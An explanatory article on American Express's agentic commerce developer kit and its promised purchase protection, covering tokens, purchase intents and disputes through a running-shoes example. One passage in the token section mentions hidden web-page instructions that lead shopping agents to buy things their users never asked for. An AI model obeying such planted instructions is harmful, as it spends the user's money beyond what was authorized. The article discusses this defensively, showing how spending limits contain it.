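# American Express's developer kit for AI agent purchases and its Agent Purchase Protection

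## What American Express announced, and how card payments work

American Express, a New York company founded in 1850, issues credit cards and runs the network over which merchants accept them. On 14 April 2026 it announced two things for purchases by AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to search for, choose and buy things on a person's instructions. The Agentic Commerce Experiences (ACE) Developer Kit is a set of technical specifications that developers can follow to let their agents pay with an American Express card. Amex Agent Purchase Protection is a promise to cover the cost when an agent gets a purchase wrong.

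Selected developers could start using most of the kit that day, but American Express wrote that the protection would come "in the future." It would protect eligible Card Members, the company's term for its cardholders, from charges related to an agent's error. To qualify, the Card Member must have authorized the agent to buy, and the agent must have sent American Express the purchase intent, an authenticated record of what the Card Member wanted.

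Luke Gebb, the company's head of global innovation, was less careful about tense. If a registered agent commits an error, "we're covering that," he told Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication for online retailers. The cover was not yet in force, but anyone who read only the interviews could have concluded that it was.

Suppose a Card Member asks an agent for one pair of black running shoes, size 9, from either of two named shops, for at most $150 including delivery, by Friday. Knowing what happens when she buys the shoes herself makes it easier to understand what the agent might do with that request.

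### An ordinary card payment

Say she finds the shoes for $140 and pays on the shop's website. Three parties stand between her and the shop. The issuer is the company that gave her the card, approves each charge and bills her for it. The acquirer handles card payments for the shop. The network carries messages between the acquirer and the issuer, works out what each owes, and writes the rules that both follow. The payment then goes like this:

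1. **Checkout.** She types in her card number, its expiry date and its security code. The shop passes them to its acquirer, usually through a payment processor.
2. **Authorization request.** The acquirer sends the card details, the amount and the shop's identity to the network, which uses the first digits of the card number to find the issuer.
3. **Authorization.** The issuer checks that the account is open, that she has $140 of credit left and that the charge doesn't look like fraud. Its yes or no travels back along the same route, normally within seconds. A yes reserves part of her credit line, and no money has moved yet.
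4. **Settlement.** Once the shop ships the shoes, it submits the approved charge. The issuer pays the acquirer through the network, and the acquirer pays the shop, less a fee. The $140 appears on her next bill.
5. **Dispute, if something went wrong.** She challenges the charge with the issuer. If the issuer finds grounds, it can pull the money back from the shop through the network and the acquirer, which is a chargeback. The shop can contest it with evidence, such as a delivery receipt.

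("Authorization" in steps 2 and 3 means the issuer's approval of a charge. When a Card Member authorizes an agent, she is giving it permission to buy, and the issuer may know nothing about it.)

The message in step 2 usually doesn't list the goods. The issuer learns that a shoe shop has requested $140, but not that the shoes are black or a size 9. This rarely causes trouble, because the person paying has just looked at the cart.

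Cardholders who dispute a charge usually claim that someone else used the card, the goods never arrived, the goods didn't match their description, or the merchant charged the wrong amount. A thief or the merchant is usually to blame. Sometimes the cardholder has forgotten the purchase or regrets it, and then the merchant should win the dispute.

In step 1, the shop handles a card number that works almost anywhere until the issuer cancels it, so a thief who copies the number can spend with it elsewhere. The usual remedy is tokenization. The network, or a company working with it, creates a substitute number called a payment token and keeps a private record of which real card it stands for. The shop processes the token as it would any card number, and the network looks up the real account before the issuer decides whether to approve the payment. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet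 With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes a token of this kind, with its own card number, security code and expiration date. Phone wallets used tokens for years before there was interest in giving them to agents. Tokens are attractive for agents because the token's creator can restrict it, for instance to one amount or a short period, and the agent never holds the real number.

### One company in place of three

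Visa and Mastercard, the largest American networks, rely on other companies to issue cards and serve shops. A bank such as JPMorgan Chase issues the Visa card, and a different bank or payment company, the acquirer, serves the shop. If the fee on the $140 shoes were 2.5 percent, the shop would receive $136.50. The issuer, the network and the acquirer would divide the remaining $3.50, with the issuer normally getting the largest share.

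American Express often fills all three roles itself, an arrangement called a closed-loop network. When it does, it keeps the whole fee and deals directly with both the cardholder and the shop. But other banks also issue cards that run on its network, and outside payment companies sign up many of its smaller merchants. The short terms on *The next generation of commerce*, the company's web page about the kit, limit the protection to US credit cards from its own issuing companies.

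The closed loop gives American Express a clear advantage in handling agent purchases, because it needs less agreement from other companies. A record of what the cardholder wanted is useful only if it reaches whoever approves the charge and decides the dispute. As the issuer, American Express can accept the record, judge the charge against it and refund the customer with its own money. On Visa's network, a great many banks issue the cards, and each would have to receive the record, understand it and agree on what follows from it. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, issuers and networks don't yet routinely exchange information on what a consumer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, a standards body that the large card networks own together, is developing a framework for sharing it.

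Gebb told Digital Commerce 360 that other schemes for agent payments had not included the issuer, and that an issuer brings "legitimate financial liability for transactions." He also said of other payment technology companies that "none of them answer the phone."

He is persuasive about who can pay for a mistake, but the company's claim that it can see one needs qualification. American Express says the closed loop gives it "an end-to-end view of every transaction." Although it owns both ends of the chain, the authorization request doesn't include details such as the colour of the shoes. The merchant or the agent still has to send that information, which is why the kit has a separate service for it.

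### When an agent places the order

Payment systems are built on the assumption that a person browses, decides and carries out each step. American Express's *Building Trust in AI-Powered Transactions with Amex Agentic Commerce Experiences* (2026), a post by the company's engineers, says that AI agents break this assumption. The Card Member tells the agent once what she wants, and the agent compares products, picks one and pays when her conditions are met, perhaps days later and with nobody watching. The merchant's side of the payment changes little in the system the post describes, since the merchant receives a token and processes it through its existing systems.

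The issuer's position changes more. In step 3, it judged whether its customer was likely to be making the charge, using clues such as her device and usual habits. An automated checkout from a data centre resembles what fraudsters do with stolen card numbers. The issuer can't easily tell a customer's agent from an unauthorised bot unless someone identifies the agent and shows that the customer approved.

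JPMorgan Chase blocks purchases by AI agents that have been given its customers' card numbers, while agents already shop with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The article also describes a workaround from the payment company Stripe, a single-use virtual card that lets agents' purchases go through. Merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept.

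Better identification would not prevent an agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent orders the right model in size 9, for $140, from one of the two shops, but picks navy, the wrong color. The shop sends the navy shoes on time, as ordered. The Card Member asked this agent to buy shoes, so no stranger has used her card, and she wasn't careless. The issuer sees nothing wrong with the charge, because she named the shop and the amount is under her limit. The usual complaints about a charge fit this case badly because the agent, which is neither the buyer nor the seller, made the mistake. Gebb called the case "a new paradigm" to Digital Commerce 360 and said that nobody had yet worked out how to deal with it.

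A token would not have prevented the error. It can limit the agent to spending $150, and perhaps to two shops, but it cannot restrict the color to black. Showing that the agent made a mistake requires a trustworthy record of the request and some evidence of what the agent bought.

### The five services and their status on launch day

The kit splits this work into five services. The table shows each service's purpose and the status American Express published for it on launch day, with the protection listed below the services.

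| Part | Purpose | Status on 14 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Registration | American Express verifies an agent and gives it an ID | Specification in development |
| Account Enablement | A Card Member enrols a card for use by an agent | Specification available |
| Intent Intelligence | The agent passes on what the Card Member wants to buy, and within what limits | Specification available |
| Payment Credentials | American Express issues a payment token for the purchase | Specification available |
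| Cart Context | American Express receives details of the goods in the cart | Specification in development |
| Agent Purchase Protection | American Express covers eligible charges caused by a registered agent's error | Promised "in the future" |

On launch day, developers could read how to enrol a card, record a request and obtain a token, but the specifications for registering agents and for Cart Context were unfinished. A purchase can qualify for the protection only if a registered agent makes it. Cart Context could show American Express that a cart held navy shoes when the purchase intent called for black ones, though Gebb described the service as optional for merchants.

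The main dates since then, up to early December 2026, are these:

- **22 April:** American Express published its engineers' post on how the kit works.
- **6 October:** American Express released a playbook to help merchants prepare for agents.
- **13 October:** American Express published its Intent Intelligence framework, as Targeted News Service recorded. Zerucha (2026), in *AMEX, Marqeta, Visa, PayPal Among Giants Announcing Fintech Products And Partnerships*, describes it as a recommended way to capture and authenticate a purchase intent before the agent pays.
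- **13 November:** OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced the first product to use the ACE kit.
- **4 December:** Apetrei (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, reported its extension to subscribers on a cheaper ChatGPT plan.

The list doesn't include a start date for Agent Purchase Protection. Apetrei's report mentions the benefits and protections that already come with the relevant card, but no new cover for agent error.

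### The company's reasons and its supporters

The main reason American Express gives is that people won't trust software to spend their money unless they know someone will put mistakes right. American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce* provides some outside support for this, citing research by Visa and the polling company Morning Consult in which consumers wanted protection before they let agents pay. However, the article's examples of protection are approval steps and other guardrails, not refunds after a purchase.

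The trust argument rests on a commercial one. *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026) reports that Gebb, asked about the cost of covering agents' errors, said that agents will improve and that Card Members who feel safe using them will bring more spending to the network. The article gives no estimate of the cost or the added spending. Offering the coverage in April carried little financial risk because agents were making so few purchases. Gebb joked that there had "probably been as many press releases" about agents' purchases as transactions. American Express had completed "thousands" of agent payments by then, in tests with AI companies, according to American Banker. In the research that accompanied American Express's October playbook, 62 percent of merchants expected agents that shop for customers to have a moderate or significant effect on their business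 within a year.

American Express expects the kit to reduce disputes and chargebacks for merchants, but in April it gave no figures. A spokesperson told Kubinec that the kit gives payment credentials only to verified agents, and that American Express authenticates the Card Member before an agent can act. Those checks should help against stolen cards and rogue bots. They don't stop a verified agent, working for an authenticated customer, from buying the wrong item, such as navy shoes when the customer wanted another color. Agents could well reduce disputes over fraud and add disputes over mistaken purchases.

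American Express also wants its cards and their perks to remain visible as shopping moves into chat windows. Its stated priorities include offering restaurant bookings on AI platforms through Resy, its reservation service, followed by its travel service and merchant offers. It also plans to build its own AI shopping features.

American Express lists sixteen companies as supporters of this work. Adyen, Fiserv, Global Payments, PayPal and Stripe process payments. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI build AI models or the products around them. Cloudflare sells security, Forter screens for fraud, and VGS stores card data safely. Crossmint and Nekuda are young companies that build payment tools for agents. Delta, Expedia Group and Hilton sell travel.

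The list of supporters shows interest more than use, since American Express doesn't define what a supporter has agreed to do. Seven months passed before Gebb called ChatGPT Wallet the company's first ACE integration, Newsroom America reported. The list doesn't include Anthropic, although Gebb had named its model Claude, along with ChatGPT, as the sort of outside agent the kit was for.

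## Registering the agent, enrolling the card and recording the purchase intent

A developer registers an agent with American Express once, and a Card Member links her card to that agent once. Each shopping task then needs its own purchase intent. All three steps happen before the agent reaches a checkout, and a mistake at this stage can go unnoticed until the wrong item arrives.

### Applying to use the kit

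A developer applies through American Express's developer website, giving a name, a company email address, and the company's name and country. The journalist Lin (林, 2026) reports in *美國運通公開AI購物授權框架，代買前先確認條件* that the developer must then sign a confidentiality agreement to get the full guide and specifications, and that registering and connecting an agent also requires American Express's approval and a contract with the company. Applying doesn't guarantee either. Developers in Taiwan could already apply in October, although American Express hadn't said whether Taiwanese cards would work for agents' purchases.

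So when American Express called three of its five specifications "available" in April, it meant available to developers who accept these conditions. In its press release, the company referred to "select developers." Everyone else can learn the general design from the engineers' posts, the newsroom articles and the short terms of the protection.

American Express says registration exists so that "only trusted agents" can transact on its network, but neither its April press release nor its engineers' later post explains what an agent must do to qualify. The company might test how well an agent shops, or it might only check who built the agent and how securely it connects. The difference matters to customers because the second kind of check wouldn't show whether an agent can buy the right item, such as black shoes rather than navy ones.

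An agent that passes receives an ID, "so we know what agent we're dealing with," Gebb told Digital Commerce 360. He expects the ID to become more useful as purchases accumulate. Banks already judge a charge partly by the customer's spending patterns and location, and Gebb told the financial technology newsletter This Week in Fintech that they would also need to follow the track records of different types of agents. If one agent kept ordering the wrong size, American Express could in principle notice the pattern and suspend the agent.

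By mid-October developers could apply to register an agent, but 林 found that American Express still hadn't published its promised list of registered agents. A Card Member therefore couldn't check whether her agent was registered, even though her future cover for the agent's errors depends on registration.

### How American Express knows which agent is calling

The company that runs the agent uses an API, a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another, to ask American Express to enrol a card, create a purchase intent or issue a payment token. American Express sends notifications back, for example when a Card Member has verified her identity. It also plans to offer ready-made software that would save developers some of the work of connecting.

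Every request must come from a verified partner or agent, and American Express names mutual TLS and OAuth as standard methods for checking this.

TLS is the encryption behind the padlock symbol in a web browser. When someone visits a shop's website, the shop's server presents a certificate, a file in which a trusted authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to that shop. The server then proves that it holds the matching secret key. The visitor's browser usually doesn't have to prove its identity. Mutual TLS requires the agent's server to present a certificate and prove that it holds the matching secret key too, so an impostor who copied only the certificate couldn't connect.

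OAuth deals with what the caller may do. The agent's server identifies itself and receives an access token, a string of characters that works for a limited time and for certain actions. It attaches the token to its later requests. One access token might let it create purchase intents but not enrol new cards, and American Express can withdraw the permission without disturbing anyone else's. Many people have used OAuth without knowing it, when they let one website see their calendar on another without handing over a password. (An access token can't pay for anything. It has nothing to do with the substitute card numbers that the kit also calls tokens.)

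American Express also makes each step depend on a digitally signed item tied to one purchase intent, because even a verified caller might send false or altered data. A digital signature is a value computed from the data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changed a limit of $150 to $500 after signing, the signature would no longer match. The signed items also expire quickly and include protection against replay attacks, in which a criminal records a valid request and sends it again.

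These methods are well established and good at showing which company's system sent a request, but they can't show that the agent understood its customer. They also don't help the shoe shop tell a genuine shopping agent from a bot using its name, because the exchange takes place between the agent's company and American Express.

American Express (2025) announced that it was working with the security company Cloudflare to use Web Bot Auth in its agent program. Under this protocol, an agent signs its requests to a website, and the site checks the signature against a public key that the agent's operator published. A bot that copies an agent's name still can't produce the signature without the secret key.

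### Agents that log in as the customer

A cruder way to give an agent access to an account is to hand over the username and password. The agent then signs in as the customer, and the company that runs the account may not be able to tell the two apart and can't easily restrict the agent to one task. To shut the agent out, the customer has to change her password.

American Express has started to block this route. On 27 November it told customers that an agent signing in with their credentials "may no longer be able to connect," according to a reader's report in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). A month earlier, PYMNTS's *Amex Plans Job Cuts, Sets AI Rules as Gen Z Spending Jumps* (2026) reported that the company was setting rules for how outside agents access customers' accounts and benefits.

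The November warning concerns American Express accounts. An agent can still type a card number into a shop's checkout page, though the planned protection would not cover that purchase. The change makes sense for security, because a password gives an agent far more power than it needs to make a purchase. It also lets American Express decide which agents can reach its customers, and gives developers who dislike the contract fewer ways to avoid it.

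### Enrolling the card

With a registered agent, the Card Member never shares her password. Enrolment goes roughly like this:

1. **Choosing the card.** She adds her American Express card in the agent's app, and the company behind the agent sends an enrolment request.
2. **Authentication.** She proves to American Express, as the issuer, that the card is hers.
3. **Controls.** She sets limits on how the agent may use the card.
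4. **Linking.** American Express logs the connection between her, the card and this particular agent.

The second step keeps out a thief who has only the card number. Issuers commonly send a one-time code to the customer's phone, or ask her to approve the request in the issuer's app with a fingerprint or face scan. Some of these methods are much stronger than others, and the engineers' April post doesn't name the one American Express uses.

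The controls can include spending limits, merchant restrictions and limits on how often the agent may buy. For example, a Card Member might cap an agent at $300 a month and give it a task with its own $150 limit. She might also want it to ask her before buying from a shop she has never used.

Enrolment does not authorize the agent to buy anything. "If there's no directive, there is no authorization to purchase," Gebb told Digital Commerce 360. He also said American Express would use the link from enrolment over time to share personalized offers.

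American Express also wants to show Card Members all their agents in its mobile app. Gebb described a screen listing every agent that has the card on file and every open purchase intent, with completed purchases matched to their intents. The following week, he told This Week in Fintech that Card Members could cancel an open intent in the app, which would remove the agent's permission to purchase.

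He used the present tense in that interview, but American Express listed the feature among the things it was building and labelled its demonstration as illustrative. Cancellation may also vary by agent. In 林's account of the October framework, who changes, cancels and stores an authorization depends on how each partner connects to the kit. Some Card Members may therefore have to cancel through the agent's app.

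A list of open intents would help a Card Member avoid buying the same thing twice. Suppose she buys the shoes herself at one of the two shops on Wednesday. Her agent still has permission to buy a pair, so she could end up with two unless she remembers to cancel. The same thing could happen if she gave the errand to two agents to see which did better, because each would hold a valid purchase intent for one pair and follow it correctly.

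### Turning a request into a purchase intent

The Card Member might type, "Find me some black running shoes, size 9, from either of these two shops, no more than $150 with delivery, and I need them by Friday." A payment system needs this request as conditions that a computer can store and compare with a purchase, and in the ACE kit the agent converts it.

In April, American Express said that a purchase intent records what the agent should buy, where, for how much, and when it needs further approval. The Intent Intelligence framework of 13 October added detail, including an expiry date and the number of transactions. It also put the steps in order, as 林 describes:

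1. The agent organizes the request and its limits into a set of conditions.
2. The Card Member authenticates herself and confirms the conditions as the agent has written them.
3. The system creates an Intent ID, a reference number for the purchase intent. It also creates a Proof of Intent Token, which carries the main limits.
4. The agent uses the Proof of Intent Token to request a payment token for the checkout.

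The Intent ID makes it possible to find the right record later, and the Proof of Intent Token is evidence that the Card Member agreed to its limits. Both can help American Express approve or decline the charge and handle a dispute. The issuer would learn from them, before the purchase, what the customer wanted.

The record for the running shoes might look like this. The layout, field names and values are invented because the actual specification is confidential.

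| Field | Recorded value | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Running shoes, black | Her request |
| Size | US women's 9 | She said "size 9"; the agent added the rest |
| Quantity | One pair | The agent's reading of "some" shoes |
| Merchants | Shop A or Shop B | Her request |
| Maximum total | $150, including delivery and sales tax | She mentioned delivery; the agent added tax |
| Delivery | No later than Friday | The agent's reading of "by Friday" |
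| Permission expires | Thursday, 6 p.m. | The agent's estimate of the last safe time to order |
| Number of purchases | One | The agent's inference |
| Ask again if | Neither shop has the shoes in black within the limit | The agent's suggestion |
| Confirmation | Card Member authenticated, Monday, 9:12 a.m. | The system |
| Intent ID | EXAMPLE-001 | The system |

Her request was clearer than most, but the agent still had to fill several gaps. A US women's 9 is about a size and a half smaller than a men's 9. If the shoes cost $140 before an 8 percent sales tax, the total is $151.20, which is over the limit only if the limit includes tax. "By Friday" could mean that the shoes should arrive by Friday or that the agent should order them by then. An agent that chose the second reading could order the shoes on Friday afternoon and fully comply with its own record, but she would not have them for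 the weekend.

The Proof of Intent Token contains only the main limits. A payment system can easily enforce a spending limit because every charge has an amount, but checking a color requires details of the cart, which belong to the next stage.

### Permissions that last longer than one purchase

The shoe errand needs one purchase from one shop, but a Proof of Intent Token can allow several purchases, or cover more than one merchant, if the Card Member has confirmed those terms. Gebb's example of a complicated request is a unicorn-themed party for a three-year-old, for which the agent might put together a cart of ten items. One shop might not stock them all.

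The recorded number of purchases can prevent duplicate orders. Suppose the agent orders the shoes, the shop's website freezes before showing a confirmation, and the agent tries again. If the permission covers a single purchase, the second attempt should fail. If the agent had recorded "up to three purchases" for flexibility, the Card Member might receive two pairs and have a harder time explaining why the second order was wrong.

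The expiry date matters most when the agent has to wait. Gebb described someone who tells an agent to buy a product if its price falls at any time in the next month. American Express keeps the purchase intent separate from the payment token, so the agent can request a token when the price drops instead of holding a working one all month. American Express then checks that the intent is still valid and that the purchase meets its conditions.

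By then, the person may have forgotten the instruction or changed her mind, and nobody asks whether she still wants the item unless the record requires it. The budget is therefore probably the most important field in a long-running intent. Gebb told This Week in Fintech that American Express would likely make it compulsory. ChatGPT Wallet, the first product to use the kit, is more cautious. Apetrei reported in December that its users can check the final cart and confirm each purchase before the agent goes to checkout.

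### When the summary is wrong

The October framework is largely an attempt to deal with agents' mistakes. Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026), a French report on its release, argued that the real issue with shopping agents is what happens when they get it wrong. American Express lists several such mistakes, according to 林. The agent may misunderstand the request, put the wrong goods in the cart, or change the cart after the Card Member has confirmed. Only the misunderstanding happens before checkout, and American Express relies on the Card Member to catch it when she reads the agent's summary.

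If the agent leaves out the word "black," the Card Member might glance at the summary, see running shoes, her size, the two shops and the $150 limit, and confirm. If the agent then buys the navy pair, the purchase matches the record she approved, even though the agent ignored part of her request.

The published terms define an eligible error by comparison with the "Card Member-authenticated purchase intent." Read literally, they might not cover her. The agent made the original mistake, but she then authenticated an intent that didn't mention a color, which made it her own instruction.

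Gebb told This Week in Fintech that American Express would use the shared intent, which rests on "the words typed or spoken by a human to their agent," to tell an agent's error from a customer's regret. But he also expects the agent to summarize those words back to the customer before sharing them. If American Express receives only the summary, it can't tell whether the agent left out a word. The original conversation would be the best evidence, but the agent's company may hold it and might have little interest in proving that its own product was at fault.

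American Express could reduce this risk by requiring agents to send the customer's exact words alongside the summary. That would help in a dispute, but it would also give American Express a good deal of private conversation.

The confirmation step will probably work best at the start, when Card Members are still curious about what their agents are doing. After dozens of purchases, they are likely to click through the summaries as people do with cookie notices. Adding more fields would help them catch more mistakes if they read the summary, but would make them less likely to read it.

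### Vague words and private details

Some requests are hard to record even when the agent understands them. If the Card Member asks for "comfortable" shoes, nobody can verify from the purchase whether the agent succeeded. Gebb expects the summaries to improve over time by removing such "loose language." American Express has a financial reason to want this, and so does the customer, because the short terms warn that claims may fail when the wording is subjective.

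An agent might replace a vague word like "comfortable" with something measurable, such as "an average rating of at least 4.5 stars from 500 or more buyers." American Express could check that, but the Card Member never asked for it, and a highly rated shoe may still hurt her feet. The unicorn party theme is also vague. Plates with a unicorn on them clearly fit, but rainbow plates might or might not, depending on the parent and perhaps the child.

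An agent may also pass on too much personal information, since a conversation that produces a shopping request may cover a divorce or a diagnosis that the user wouldn't tell a card company about. 林 reports that American Express's technical document for the October framework says the purchase summary should leave out personal details unrelated to the transaction.

Leaving out private details is easy in a simple case. If the Card Member explains that she is taking up running after knee surgery, the agent can record the shoes and omit the surgery. It is harder when the private detail is the reason for a condition on the purchase. Someone who needs a wide fit because of diabetes wants the agent to record the wide fit but not the diabetes. In Gebb's party example, the child's age is personal information, but without it the agent might buy decorations that a toddler could choke on.

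American Express will store health information it has no use for if the agent removes too little, but if the agent removes too much, the record may lose a purchase condition that the customer then may not be able to show she set. She can catch either mistake when she confirms the summary, if she checks for both.

### Is there a verified person behind the agent?

Raj Ananthanpillai, the founder and chief executive of Trua, said in VentureBeat's *Inside AMEX’s agentic commerce stack*, published in May, that the ACE kit and comparable tools from Stripe and Google are excellent at proving authorizations and moving money, but "leave upstream human validation opaque and underdeveloped." He wants a strong cryptographic link showing that an agent acts with the explicit authority of a verified human owner. Without one, he expects more fraud and chargebacks, more customers disowning purchases they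 made, and purchases by people under sanctions.

Trua sells identity verification, so Ananthanpillai would benefit if the industry agreed with him. His objection still deserves an answer, and it is stronger for some parts of the process than for others.

US banks have to verify the identity of people who open accounts, and they screen customers against sanctions lists. When American Express issues a card itself, it does this work before an agent is involved. Enrolment then checks that the person linking the card is the customer American Express has already verified. Confirming this would be much harder in a payment system with no issuer.

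However, enrolment alone leaves a large gap because it doesn't verify who is using the agent at the time of a purchase. Suppose the Card Member links her card in March, and in June someone breaks into her account with the agent and tells it to buy a $900 phone. The agent is registered and the card is properly enrolled, so neither check would reveal the intruder. A teenager using a parent's account would raise the same problem without a break-in.

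The October framework includes a fresh check for each purchase intent, which would close much of this gap. The Card Member has to authenticate herself and confirm the conditions before the Proof of Intent Token is created. In the spring, American Express had promised that agents would transact only after "explicit approval of a purchase intent," but it didn't explain on its page about the kit how it would know who had approved. Ananthanpillai's objection was stronger when he made it, five months before the framework came out.

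The new check's effectiveness depends on details missing from 林's account, including the method and who carries it out. Criminals regularly trick people into reading out codes sent by text message, but a key stored on the customer's phone and unlocked with her fingerprint is much harder to steal. If the agent's company performs the check and reports only the result, American Express is trusting that company as well as the customer. When an intent allows several purchases over a month, even a strong check happens only at the beginning, unless the record requires further approval.

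Ananthanpillai's complaint about opacity is more convincing. Merchants can't inspect the link between the agent and the Card Member, and outside researchers can't test it from specifications they aren't allowed to discuss. Both have to rely on American Express's assurance that the link works. Merchants may not mind if American Express also bears the loss when it fails.

If someone takes over an agent, American Express treats the purchase as fraud, not as an agent's error, according to Musat (2026), who interviewed Gebb for the payments publication The Paypers. The Card Member would then have to show that she didn't authorize the purchase, or at least dispute the evidence that she did. The Intent ID and the Proof of Intent Token can prove only that someone passed the check and confirmed the conditions, so VentureBeat overstates their value when it describes them as definitive proof of authorization.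 They would make it harder for a dishonest customer to disown a purchase, but an honest one could also have more trouble convincing American Express that someone else confirmed it.

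## Issuing the payment token and checking the cart

On Tuesday the agent finds black running shoes in the right size at Shop A, for $140 with delivery and tax. The Card Member confirmed her purchase intent on Monday, but the agent still has nothing to pay with. American Express creates the payment token only when the agent asks for one, and the checkout then goes like this:

1. The agent's company asks American Express for a payment token and sends the Proof of Intent Token from Monday with the request.
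2. American Express checks that the intent is still valid and that the purchase meets its limits.
3. American Express issues a payment token for that intent, and the agent uses it at Shop A's checkout.
4. Shop A charges the token through its existing card systems.
5. American Express looks up the real account, checks the charge against the token's limits, and approves or declines it.

### Two chances to stop a bad charge

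An intent would fail the validity check in step 2 if it had expired or the Card Member had cancelled it. To check the limits, American Express needs to know the price and the shop. Shop A hasn't requested any money yet, so these details presumably come from the agent, which may have them wrong, for example if it read the price before the website added the delivery charge.

Step 5 gives American Express better evidence because the amount now comes from the shop. If the agent reported $140 and Shop A requests $165, American Express can decline the charge even though it issued the token. Gebb told VentureBeat that if a customer wanted to spend only $500, the token "won't allow for a purchase of $600."

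A limit like this works no matter how badly the agent gets its task wrong. Some web pages contain hidden instructions for visiting agents to do things their users never asked for, and AI models sometimes follow them. If the agent followed such instructions and tried to buy a $600 phone with the token for the shoes, the charge would still fail.

Gebb described overspending differently to This Week in Fintech that spring. If an agent accidentally exceeds its budget, he said, "we approve the transaction," and the Card Member can then ask American Express to reimburse her. Taken literally, the two answers conflict, because a blocked charge leaves nothing to refund.

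He may have had different budgets in mind. An agent might buy party supplies from three shops, staying under the limit each time but spending far more in total than the parent intended. American Express might also allow some slack, because a $150 limit enforced to the cent would stop a $151.20 purchase that most people would accept. The difference matters to the Card Member, who may have to find other shoes if American Express declines the charge but has to file a claim if it approves the charge.

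### Why a copied request shouldn't work twice

A thief might intercept the data in these steps and try to use it. Each step depends on a signed item that soon expires. The signature would reveal any change to the item, but an exact copy would still have a valid signature.

Malicious software on the agent's server could record a request for a payment token and replay it five minutes later. American Express would receive a properly signed request for shoes that the Card Member did want, and it might issue a second token. Systems usually prevent this by putting a unique number in each request, keeping a list of the numbers they have accepted, and rejecting any request whose number is already on the list. Giving requests a short lifetime also helps, because old copies expire and the list needs to cover only recent requests. The engineers at American Express say that the kit has protections against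 replay, but they don't say which ones.

### One use or several

Gebb told This Week in Fintech that American Express creates a "single-use token for a given intent." According to 林, an authorization under the October framework can work once or several times, at one or more merchants. These descriptions are of different tokens, so the difference between them does not show a change of policy.

Gebb meant the payment token, which the agent gives to the shop. The agent obtains it by sending American Express a Proof of Intent Token, which is reusable. An agent with permission for three purchases could therefore collect three payment tokens and use each once. It is unclear from 林's account whether a payment token can also be used more than once.

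Because the payment token works only once, a thief who copies it from Shop A after the purchase cannot use it. If he gets it before the purchase, he can spend at most $150, once, at one of two shoe shops, before Thursday evening. The agent's own purchase would then fail, which would reveal that something was wrong.

Gebb also said that American Express would authorize a charge on the token only if it involved the agent the token was for. If the token leaked, the company would know which agent to investigate. An ordinary card number may be on file at dozens of shops, so the issuer often can't tell where a thief got it.

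Permission for several purchases creates more risk. Three purchases of up to $150 each could cost $450, unless the record also limits the total. A thief who stole only the Proof of Intent Token would gain little, because American Express accepts requests only from verified partners and agents. But someone who took over the agent could keep requesting payment tokens until they reached the permitted number.

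An agent can also repeat an unintentional mistake. Begeek reported that American Express expects agents to reorder household goods such as toilet paper with few limits beyond price and size. An agent that chose the wrong $25 pack every month would waste $150 in six months, and each charge would look routine.

Strict single use can block part of an order, though, because online shops often split orders into several parcels and charge the card as each one ships. If the unicorn party supplies ship in three boxes, American Express has to recognize the three charges as one purchase. Otherwise, some of the supplies might not arrive.

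### What a token can enforce

When Shop A requests payment, American Express learns the amount, the merchant and the time. The token identifies the intent the charge belongs to, and American Express can count the earlier charges. It can enforce any condition that depends only on these facts. Enforcing the other conditions requires details of the cart and often some judgment.

The table applies this division to the shoes. The Card Member didn't ask for shoes she could return, but many people would want that.

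| Condition | What American Express needs to check it | Can the token enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| At most $150 in total | Amount of the charge | Yes |
| Shop A or Shop B | Merchant's identity | Usually |
| Order by Thursday, 6 p.m. | Time of the charge | Yes |
| One purchase | Count of earlier charges | Yes |
| One pair | Quantity in the cart | No |
| Black | Product details, and a view of what counts as black | No |
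| US women's 9 | Size in the cart, and the sizing system | No |
| Arrives by Friday | Delivery estimate | No |
| Returnable | Shop's returns policy for that item | No |

The merchant limit works only "usually" because the charge may show the name of a marketplace or payment company the shop uses instead of the shop's own name. American Express would then have to work out that the name refers to Shop A.

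A limit of one purchase also doesn't guarantee that the agent will buy only one pair. The agent could put two $70 pairs in a single $140 order and stay within every limit the token can enforce. Those limits wouldn't block the navy shoes either.

Some of these mistakes are easy to catch in the cart, such as a quantity of two. Color is harder to check because shops use names like "onyx" and "midnight." Onyx shoes are probably black, but midnight shoes could be black or navy, and a photograph would be a better guide than the name. Sizes can be hard to match too, since a US women's 9 might be listed as a European 40 or 41, depending on the brand.

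Delivery dates are predictions. If Shop A estimates three to five business days for an order placed on Tuesday, the shoes could arrive as early as Friday or as late as the following Tuesday. A careful agent would look for faster delivery. But if the shop promises Friday and the parcel comes on Saturday, the agent has done what she asked and the shop or its courier is at fault.

In an interview with Digital Commerce 360, Gebb gave an example of an agent's error in which a customer asks for green shoes and the agent buys red ones that can't be returned. The color clearly violates her request, but the returns policy probably doesn't unless the purchase intent mentioned returns. The policy still determines whether she can get her money back from the shop.

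Some conditions can't be checked even with a full description of the purchase. Tearsheet's *Micro Case Study*, an article about the kit, gives the example of a customer who asks for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and gets one beside a busy street. A token can enforce the $250 limit if the record specifies whether it applies to one night or the whole stay, but the booking details probably won't mention the traffic. Gebb told Tearsheet that the recorded intent is something "the system can evaluate and enforce." That is true of the price limit, but whether a room is quiet is a matter of opinion.

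### Sharing the cart

Cart Context is the kit's service for sending American Express the details that a charge leaves out. American Express wants to use them when authorizing charges and investigating disputes. If the cart arrives before American Express issues the token, the company could see the navy shoes and refuse to issue it, but a cart that arrives the next day can only help settle a dispute.

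The service is optional for merchants, and Gebb told Digital Commerce 360 that they might share carts "in order to smooth out any disputes or chargebacks." Agents built with the kit can also submit carts, VentureBeat reported. A cart from the merchant is better evidence, because the merchant knows what it is about to send, while the agent may be repeating its own mistake. If the agent took "midnight" to mean black, it could report to American Express that the cart contains black shoes, and the check would miss the error.

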